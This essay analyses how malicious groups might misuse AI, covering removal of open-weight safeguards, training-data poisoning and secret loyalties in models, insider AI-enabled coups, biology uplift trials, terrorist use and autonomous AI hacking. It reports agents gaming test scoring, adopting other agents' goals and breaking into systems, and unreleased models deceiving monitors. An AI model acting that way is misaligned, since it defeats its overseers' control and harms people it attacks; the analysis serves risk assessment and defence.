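Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. AISI points out that a developer can monitor and ban users only while it controls access to the model, which it no longer does after releasing the weights, and that further training can often easily remove a model's refusals. AISI had little need for such training with V4-Pro, which refused tasks only occasionally and usually complied when asked again.

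Some researchers have therefore tried to make refusals harder to undo. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training by repeatedly retraining a copy of the model to misbehave, then adjusting the original so that the retraining worked less well. The resulting model withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that modest changes to the attack could defeat defences of this kind. The developer has to guess before release which methods an attacker will use, and the attacker can keep trying new ones on their own copy.

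Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones at everything else. They also resisted relearning the filtered knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much retraining as existing defences, added after a model's main training, could withstand.

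A lack of computing power wouldn't stop anyone from going that far. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 calculations. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second would finish in under nine hours, for about $17 at Hyperstack's price. Collecting the text and knowing which parts mattered would be harder. Three hundred million tokens is about 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books on the right kind of biology. A group that could do this would already have some of the expertise it wanted from the model.

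The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for instance through a search tool. So filtering makes a model less useful for learning what isn't easily available elsewhere, but the model can still explain a paper that the group has found. Filtering also works best for knowledge that is separate from the rest of what the model needs. A developer can leave out papers on making viruses more contagious and still have a good general assistant. Hacking would be much harder to leave out, because finding a flaw in a program to exploit it takes nearly the same skills as finding it to fix it.

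So far, these methods have only been shown to work on small models. They also depend on developers choosing to use them. Filtering has to happen before training, which for a large model means before the developer has spent most of its money, so it can't help with weights that are already public.

### The case for publishing anyway

Open-weight models are useful to many people who mean no harm. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. A business can adapt one to its own work and doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

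Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large share of the world's published models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, calls this overstated. He thinks attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both can be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work in the middle of an attack, and most hospitals don't.

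A more careful argument for release concerns marginal risk, the risk that a published model adds to what would exist without it. If a model explains how to culture a bacterium but a library book does too, the model's marginal risk is small even though its answer looks alarming. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to name a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and show how much risk an open model adds. They also ask how easily people could defend against the added risk and what assumptions the answer depends on. When they applied these questions to cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, they found too little research to say how much risk open models added.

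That was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2024, when many warnings didn't compare models with a search engine. But it didn't show that the risk was low, and models have improved enormously since. Evaluations like the one of K3 fill part of that gap by comparing a new model with the best one already available for download. K3 raised the average progress through the simulated network from step 11 to step 17, and that difference roughly measures what its release added for someone who couldn't use a closed model.

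Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss the cumulative increase when many developers publish one after another. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous model, ten releases multiply that chance by about 2.6, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Marginal risk is also hard to judge at release because a new technique could later make the same weights more dangerous, and nobody can take them back.

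Moonshot's K3 gives a realistic idea of what one developer can achieve by withholding a model's weights. If Moonshot had not released K3's weights, malicious groups would still have had GLM-5.2, and by mid-October GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index. Assuming that GLM-5.3 can do whatever K3 can, Moonshot could have delayed those groups by less than three months.

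## Whether an outsider could overtake the leading developers

Even a group that stole a leading developer's newest weights and training code would only catch up with that developer, which would probably already be training a better model. To seize control of the world, the group would have to build an even better one and keep its lead long enough to use it.

### The next training run

Developers keep most details of their training runs secret, so the public figures are estimates and soon go out of date. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, from October 2025, collects several of these figures. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. He thought a training run of 10^27 operations (single additions or multiplications)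 would need at least 200,000 of them. Even OpenAI would have struggled to spare that many, because it also needs chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments.

A run half that size takes 5 × 10^26 operations. If the group had 64 accelerators, the number Moonshot recommends for running K3, and each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they would perform 2.56 × 10^16 operations a second. The run would then take about 620 years.

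A group that stole a model's weights could continue training that model instead of starting from zero. But if the model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, doubling its training would take another 5 × 10^26 operations and the same 620 years.

A group with more money would have a shorter wait. The run needs about 347 million chip-hours, which would cost about $690 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Hyperstack charged. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 161,000 chips. A criminal syndicate with $1 million could buy one seven-hundredth of the run. A cult with $100 million could buy a seventh, if someone would rent it tens of thousands of chips without asking what they were for. Either group would also have to pay for the experiments that come before a big run, although the stolen code would make some of them unnecessary.

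The leading companies spend far more than this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, from the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares, that the company has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms extending into 2029. Once all of it is running, that comes to about $3.1 billion a month, or $1 million every 14 minutes. Anthropic also has a ten-year agreement with Amazon for at least $110 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, puts all the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

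Anthropic and OpenAI also each employ thousands of people, and AI multiplies what they produce. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day between July and September 2026 as in 2024. A secret group would struggle to hire as many people, because it can't advertise for engineers and has to trust everyone it hires.

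The group has better prospects if it concentrates on one skill. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The later model could do far more, and he concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over almost three years came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. So a group might make a stolen model somewhat better than the original at a skill such as hacking without a giant training run. That could make an attack much worse, but it would fall well short of a general lead, because seizing the world requires being better at many things at once, and the developer can train for hacking too.

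### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

The 620-year figure assumes that training methods never improve, but they improve quickly. The halving every eight months that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, and published estimates range from about 3 to about 60 times a year.

When methods improve this fast, a group with few chips would finish sooner if it waited before starting to train. If methods improve by a factor of g each year and the group waits w years, its training run takes 620/g^w years, for a total of w + 620/g^w years. That total is smallest when g^w equals 620 × ln g. If g is 3, the group finishes soonest by waiting 5.9 years and then training for 11 months. The table shows the shortest total time to match a model that once took 5 × 10^26 operations to train.

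| Yearly gain in efficiency | 64 chips | 6,400 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 620 years | 6.2 years |
| 3 times | 6.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |

The group would rent the chips only for training. At a threefold gain, the rental would cost about $1 million for 64 chips and $100 million for 6,400. A determined group could therefore build a model as good as today's within a few years without stealing anything. This matters a great deal for harms that require only a fixed level of capability.

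Better methods don't help the group cause harm that depends on having a lead over other developers, because the leaders use the same methods. If better methods make each operation worth E times as much as before, a leader's run of C operations is worth C × E and the group's run of c operations is worth c × E, so the ratio between them is still C/c. For a group that trains on 64 chips for a year, that ratio is about 620 today. If the leaders tripled the size of their runs every year and the group's run stayed the same size, the ratio would be about 5,600 in two years.

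To get ahead, the group needs methods that the leaders don't have and that make its chips more than 620 times as productive as theirs. If methods improve 3-fold a year, that amounts to a secret lead of nearly six years over the entire industry. At 60-fold a year, the lead is only about 19 months, but the higher estimates tend to measure how little compute later developers need to match an older model's scores. Those developers can study what the older model's makers published, and some can train on its answers, whereas a group trying to pass the leaders has no one further ahead to learn from.

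A single idea might still be enough for an outsider to overtake the leading developers, as in Bostrom's example of the lone researcher who needs only the last missing piece. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives this some support in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He writes that people working on deep learning have a long history of missing simple insights for years, and he thinks AI models could conceivably produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If some of those advances need few chips to discover and use, a small group with a stolen model could find one first. However, whoever has more copies of the model searching and more chips to test what they find is more likely to get there first.

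Microsoft's experience suggests that catching up is hard even for one of the richest companies in the world. Pachocki's post reports each model's log-perplexity, the average error per token on text it hasn't seen, measured as in distillation, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. Microsoft then tested its own MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data and announced a score of 0.819, which thezvi quotes. That is roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since surpassed, so Microsoft was still behind. However, Microsoft may have chosen to build a cheaper model, and the score doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining.

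### Putting the stolen model to work on research

The thief could ask the stolen model to help design its successor. This would have been a poor plan in early 2025, because METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found that the models of that time slowed experienced programmers down. Newer models appear to speed programmers up considerably, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). However, METR no longer trusts this kind of trial, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to make quicker.

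METR published much better evidence on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On that estimate, if Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI's help.

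A capable model speeds up AI research, at least inside a company like Anthropic. Whether it would do the same for someone who stole it depends on how much the speed-up relies on computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Chips could still matter, because training compute could keep growing at its old, rapid pace without contributing to the acceleration, and Anthropic's researchers had a huge number of chips for running Claude and testing its suggestions.

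Anthropic's engineers produced 45 times as much code as in 2024. Staff using the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Yet the models improved only about twice as fast. METR considers the staff's guesses very weak evidence, and the figures don't cover exactly the same periods. Even so, something other than the speed of writing code must be holding research back, and the time it takes to run experiments is an obvious candidate. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, with low confidence, but it was assessing a company that can buy more chips.

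Pachocki, by contrast, attributes OpenAI's steep improvement in pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. He gives automation a smaller role, although AI has contributed to the design of the newest models. He and METR may both be right, because they studied different companies and different measures. If his explanation is right, a group that stole a model would find it harder to keep up with OpenAI, because it would still lack the years of investment in data centres.

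A standard formula from economics can roughly estimate how much a shortage of chips would slow a thief's research. Let the speed of research be K^a × R^(1−a), where K is the computing power for experiments, R is the amount of research work done by people and AI, and a measures how much the experiments matter. A thief with 64 chips has 1/3,125 as many as a developer using 200,000. Even if the thief gets as much research work done as the developer, its research moves at about 2% of the developer's speed if a is 0.5, and 20% if a is 0.2. But AI systems that do research also need chips. Once they do most of the work, R shrinks in the same proportion as K, and the thief's speed falls to 1/3,125 of the developer's, whatever the value of a.

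After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the model. If the model doubles everyone's speed, a thief who was progressing at 1% of the leader's pace remains at 1%. The stolen copy also becomes outdated quickly. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October.

This could change if AI starts doing all of AI research and development. Anthropic warns in its revised prospectus, as quoted by thezvi, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its successor without people, less than a year away. A small group that stole such a system would no longer need a staff of researchers, which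 is one of the things it most lacks. But it would still run far fewer copies than the developer, and the developer's advantage would probably grow with each generation.

A rival company or a government that already owns a large data centre and lacks only the model would therefore gain most from stealing an unreleased one. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, seems to worry about readers of that kind. Anthropic removed from the public version of its report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Without the removed evidence, outsiders also cannot check how much of the speed-up would remain on a small cluster.

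### Skipping the safety work

A group that doesn't care what its model does to other people can skip tests, monitoring and arguments about whether to proceed. Alexander's careless developer wins this way, but only because he has a supercomputer and everyone else's ideas. If safety work takes up a share f of a developer's time and resources, dropping it multiplies the developer's speed by 1/(1 − f). If f is 30%, the multiplier is about 1.4, so a group moving at 1% of the leaders' speed would then move at about 1.4%. For carelessness alone to make up a hundredfold disadvantage, the leaders would have to be spending 99% of their effort on safety.

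An advantage of 1.4 times could easily decide a race between developers of similar size, but one real case is less dramatic. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, it mentioned no safety testing. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it had skipped the tests, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls it extremely irresponsible if it had. The model was still slightly behind the best American ones. This doesn't prove that skipping the tests saved no time, because DeepSeek also had fewer advanced chips, but any time it saved wasn't enough to catch up.

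A malicious group would also need some of the work that developers call safety work. OpenAI found that its agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had tried to game the scoring of their test, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks and adopted other agents' goals, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Agents like these make bad research assistants, because when they report that a new training method works, somebody has to check whether it does or whether they gamed the test. A group without people who can tell the difference might use its scarce chips on a method that doesn't work, and an agent that ignores its developer's limits may also ignore the group's plans.

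### If the leaders slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. OpenAI had announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model while it strengthened security.

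The leaders would have to slow down far more than this for a small group to catch up. If the group progresses at 1% of the leaders' normal speed, it gains on them only when they slow down by more than 99%. Even if they stopped completely, a group that started four months of their normal progress behind would need 400 months, or about 33 years, to catch up. A group ten times as fast would still need more than three years. A two-week halt would let that faster group close the gap by about a day and a half of the leaders' normal progress.

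If a group stole the newest weights on the day the leading developers stopped work, it would start level with them, and any progress it made would put it ahead. But if it worked at 1% of their normal speed, its lead after a year would equal less than four days of their normal progress. The developers could close that gap within a week of resuming work, if they noticed that the group was ahead.

The leading developers have also slowed only partly so far. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its speed, a finding that covers the same months as these pauses. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

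A long agreed limit would give an outsider a better chance of catching up. Pachocki proposes that developers commit to not crossing a certain level, measured by log-perplexity among other things, until they can reliably understand and monitor what models do at that level. He expects further transformative abilities when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70. If all the large developers stopped at some level for years while other researchers kept reducing the computation that training needs, a group could eventually cross it. By the rough estimates in the table above, if the limit had been a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, a group with 6,400 chips could have reached it in one to three years, and one with 64 chips in two to seven. The leaders do much of the research on methods, so progress would probably slow and these times would lengthen. But whoever enforced the limit would have to watch smaller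 clusters every year, which is the problem in Toner's uranium analogy.

If only the leading developers stopped, another company with a large data centre would probably overtake them long before a small malicious group did. If that company published its weights, the group would still only be level with everyone else who downloaded them.

### Models the public hasn't seen

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' unreleased models are too powerful to release safely. Its reporters spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. According to Exame's summary of the report, the unreleased models are better than any public model at mathematics, science and AI research, and harder to control in tests, and some may never be released. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether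 to stop training more advanced ones.

Neither company announced a decision of that kind. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Most claims about the models come from anonymous sources, and Portfolio points out that the account contains no comparable measurements of how far control had worsened. There is some public evidence of the models' abilities, though. An unreleased version of Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in Alexander's story of a sudden jump, and volunteers who check proofs by computer say they have verified the proof.

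If these accounts are roughly right, Epoch's estimate that open-weight models lag by four months is too low, because it leaves out private models. If the best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one, a group using an open-weight model is seven months behind the frontier. Including unreleased models also changed the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, which rose from the company's earlier figure of 1.7 times to 1.9 times when METR counted them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged the risk report Anthropic published in August to have understated the acceleration.

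The same lag in months also represents more progress when the leaders are improving faster. If they now improve twice as fast as they did in 2025, a seven-month gap contains as much progress as a 14-month gap did then. Like the leaders, the developers of open-weight models have unreleased models, but a group that can only download published models can't use them.

The leaders may not be able to use all of this hidden lead, because a model that deceives the people monitoring it is risky to use for anything important, including defence against attackers. If its developer is afraid to run it, the model can't help protect a hospital, for example. The hidden models are still a further obstacle for a group that wants to overtake the leaders, unless the group has a member inside one of the companies.

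### Taking over from the inside

An insider can benefit from a leading developer's chips, staff and newest models without having to build rivals to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and AI systems could replace those people. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Heads of state or military commanders could replace human staff with AI that obeys only them. The leaders of an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to themselves. Or a few senior people could have exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities in, for instance, weapons design or strategy.

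Keeping models inside the company makes the last of these easier, because fewer people outside know what the models can do. Releasing them gives the public, rival companies and governments some of the same ability, which in this case is a safeguard.

An attacker creates a secret loyalty by changing what a model has learned, so that it serves the attacker while everyone else thinks it is serving them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes this from a basic backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. An attacker can make the backdoor harder to find by requiring two triggers at once, so that it never activates during the developer's tests. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger and looks for opportunities to help the attacker in any situation.

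It is already possible to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If each document were 1,000 tokens long and the largest model were trained on 260 billion tokens, the malicious documents would make up about one millionth of its training data. Outsiders may also be able to plant backdoors. In 2025, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and people could then use that text to bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model.

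To show what a backdoor could do at scale, Banerjee and Aarne imagine that in 2028 Chinese intelligence has poisoned a coding assistant so that it writes subtly flawed code whenever it recognises an American software project. The developer takes nine months to discover this, and by then banks and government agencies have widely installed the flawed code. The attackers in the scenario work for a state, but an employee with access to the training data could skip the hardest step, breaking into the company.

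An insider could try to train a secret loyalty into a model. Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't aware or independent enough to scheme for somebody over a long period, though they expect this could change in the near future. The insider would also have to avoid being noticed by colleagues, by checks of the training data and by tests of the finished model. Each new model would give the developer another chance to find the tampering. If that chance were an independent 30% in each generation, the tampering would survive four generations about 24% of the time. At Anthropic's recent pace, four generations could pass in about half a year.

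AI's growing role in research may help the insider. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that went into Anthropic's systems in September 2026, according to Infobae. If a model doing that work were secretly loyal to the insider, it might alter the data or code for its successor to make it loyal too, so the insider would have to succeed only once. Nobody has shown that a model can do this reliably.

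Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof records of every change, programmes to detect disloyal employees, audits of training data and models, and real-time monitoring of what models do. They consider all of these badly underdeveloped. Such measures work best against junior staff. Someone who manages the record-keepers could order exceptions, and a chief executive could see the newest model first without breaking any rule. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. This doesn't suggest that they would misuse that control, but an employee who suspected one of them would need someone outside the company to tell.

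## From a capable model to mass harm

A group that has a capable model, the money to run it and the intent to kill people can still fail, because turning a model's advice into mass harm takes further work. That work is a third possible bottleneck, alongside access to frontier models and the race with leading developers. The best-known historical evidence comes from a Japanese cult that had money, scientists and intent decades before AI models were available to help.

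### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers in the early 1990s, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught them that an apocalyptic war was coming. The cult recruited young scientists from good universities and built its own laboratories. It tried biological weapons first. In several attacks, mostly in and around Tokyo, it released what it believed to be botulinum toxin or anthrax, but caused no known casualties. It did more damage with the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

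Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, estimates that the sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, also in 2026 dollars, and killed nearly 3,000 people. Asahara's followers spent about 75 times as much as the hijackers but killed far fewer people than they wanted to.

Good advice could have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, such as growing anthrax from a harmless strain that vets use in vaccines. An experienced microbiologist would have pointed this out, and a current model might too. But the cult would then have needed to find a dangerous strain, handle it without killing its own members and spread it effectively, all of which take more than advice.

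Other failures had little to do with knowledge. The cult made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and it came out impure. A model can't make a leader patient or give his followers years of practice. Aum also had an advantage that a similar group might not have today. The Japanese police were slow to investigate a registered religious organisation, even after neighbours complained of foul smells from one of its buildings.

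One cult failed to produce a working biological weapon despite having tens of millions of dollars and a staff of graduates. We can't tell from this one case how often such groups fail.

### Novices in a laboratory

Most tests of models' biology knowledge use written questions, and models do very well on them. According to Zhang, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities found in March 2026 that novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search.

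The results were very different when people had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written instructions. The models' safety filters were off, and the people judging the samples didn't know who had used a model.

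Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The models did seem to help people get further. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 stages, and a larger share of the group with models reached each stage but one. They combined all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this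 analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that a very large benefit was unlikely.

In an earlier example, a group with a model had a 2% chance of turning the model's advice into a weapon. If the model made success 1.4 times as likely, the group would have had a 1.4% chance without it, so the model added 0.6 of a percentage point. At the top of the trial's range, it would have added about 1.2 points. In both cases the group still fails 98 times out of 100. The calculation assumes that the trial's result on harmless tasks also holds for weapons, which nobody has tested.

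### Why the models helped so little

Biologists often explain such results by pointing to tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice that can't be fully written down. Zhang cites research that treats it as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like.

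But the cell-growing task, which the researchers had expected to be hard for this reason, went much better than predicted, even without a model. Participants struggled more with analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right materials. The models often got these wrong, and novices could not tell. Participants lacked correct information, which a better model could supply, so the trial may be a weaker guide to the models of late 2026 than its careful design suggests.

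The participants' use of the models also varied widely. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded a photograph. However, Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

A determined group could also take longer than eight weeks. In about a quarter of the 272 US terrorism cases Zhang draws on, planning lasted 286 days or more.

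In other ways the participants had a much easier task than a real group would. Somebody else had built and stocked the laboratory, and they didn't have to hide their work. They could also complete the tasks separately, without joining them into one project. Even the nine people who finished the core tasks hadn't shown that they could set up a laboratory, make a dangerous virus or spread one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on its design, but Hong and colleagues say the Forum had no authority over the design.

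### What models tell people who ask

A group also needs the model to answer its questions. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, reported a pilot test that graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the responses gave help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack beyond what an ordinary search would have found.

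Models complied with 17% of requests from a user who openly wanted to cause harm and 42% of the same requests from a user who claimed to be a researcher. Across the whole test, 15% of responses included a warning or refusal and then gave the content anyway. Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests in areas that take up more of a terrorist group's time, such as avoiding detection.

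The sample included two models with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model supplied an equal share of the responses, excluding those two would raise the overall refusal rate only from 57% to about 61%, so they account for little of the overall failure to refuse.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures lower bounds, because each model got a single question with no follow-up or second attempt. That is reasonable for how often a persistent user could get an answer, but the figures aren't necessarily lower bounds on harm, since nobody tried to carry out the advice. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had identified. Nine models gave accurate, usable instructions for some kind of weapon, including explosives, but terrorists were making explosives long before these models existed.

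By July 2026 the organisation had also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI for operational help. These involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count probably misses recent cases, because evidence of AI use often emerges only when somebody is charged. But some of the victims might have died even if the attacker had had no model. The average is also about two deaths per case, which is terrible but far from the kind of catastrophe Aum wanted.

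### Whether terrorists would bother

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They pointed out that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, simple and adaptable, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. Spending records support their point about terrorists' preferences. Nearly all of the 40 Western European plots from 1994 to 2013 that Zhang used to set his spending categories cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars.

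Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this argument but draws the opposite conclusion. A model without safeguards, run on the group's own hardware, is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, as well as private. That makes it close to an ideal tool for terrorists by the sceptics' own criteria.

This reply gives good reason to think a terrorist might use a model, but much less reason to think they would use it to make a pathogen. A terrorist who prefers simple methods may well download a model and then ask it about bombs, because a bomb still takes far less work than a pathogen. The largest published models are also not that simple to run, since Kimi K3 needs a cluster of data-centre chips.

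A cheap private model therefore seems more likely to increase the number of ordinary attacks than to give most terrorists the skills of a biologist. It could matter especially to someone who becomes radicalised alone, because it can answer doubts and offer encouragement over a long conversation, even if it never provides instructions for making a weapon.

However, the habits of typical terrorists are a poor guide to the rare group that wants exotic weapons. Asahara kept paying for unusual weapons after repeated failures, even though simpler ones were available. The risk of catastrophic harm may depend less on what most terrorists do than on whether a few groups like his appear.

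### Which groups lack what

What a group would gain from a model depends on what it already has. Zhang describes possible attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, facilities, money and time. Each has four or five levels, and a group can be strong in one attribute and very weak in another. He works through two examples, a radicalised graduate researcher and a gang of five criminals. The table roughly describes some other groups by the same attributes.

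| Group | What it has | What it lacks | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicalised graduate researcher (Zhang's example) | Training in microbiology, a shared university laboratory, several months | Money, colleagues, skill with AI | Help with planning |
| Gang of five criminals (Zhang's example) | Hacking tools, rented servers, some money | Knowledge of particular targets, a long-term plan | Most of the missing knowledge |
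| Untrained individual | Intent, perhaps some savings | Expertise, facilities, helpers | Knowledge and some labour |
| Terrorist organisation | Members, leadership, sometimes money | Scientists and laboratories | Some of the scientists' expertise |
| Wealthy cult | Money, facilities, loyal staff, years to work | Experience of making weapons | Expert criticism of its plans |

A model can supply knowledge and do work on a computer, but it can't directly supply a laboratory. An untrained person may therefore learn the most from it and still be the least able to use that knowledge to make a biological weapon. A graduate researcher has less to learn from the model but already has a laboratory to work in.

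The laboratory trial tested novices, so it is weak evidence about people like the graduate researcher or the members of a wealthy cult. Someone with training can notice when a model is wrong and ask a better question. Better-equipped users may also gain more. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its Opus 4.6 model would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. But a state already has the laboratories and staff that most of the groups in the table would have to find.

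### Hacking with a model

Hackers work on computers, so they already have nearly everything they need to use a model's help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

That November, Anthropic reported that a group it suspected of working for a state had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries as part of an espionage campaign. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that most hackers had used models to write code or give advice, but these attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools and let it carry out the attack. The model explored networks, moved between machines and chose what to steal.

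Guru and colleagues compared this campaign with hundreds of other accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The campaign used 30 recognised hacking techniques, compared with 16 for the typical banned account, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk used more than 30. The campaign was unusual because the software around the model let it complete one step after another without waiting for a person.

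A small group can now get similar software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that free hacking frameworks reproduce much of it, and that every class of attacker the company investigated now works this way. The cases in the report date from December 2025 to August 2026 and include several attackers with no known government backing.

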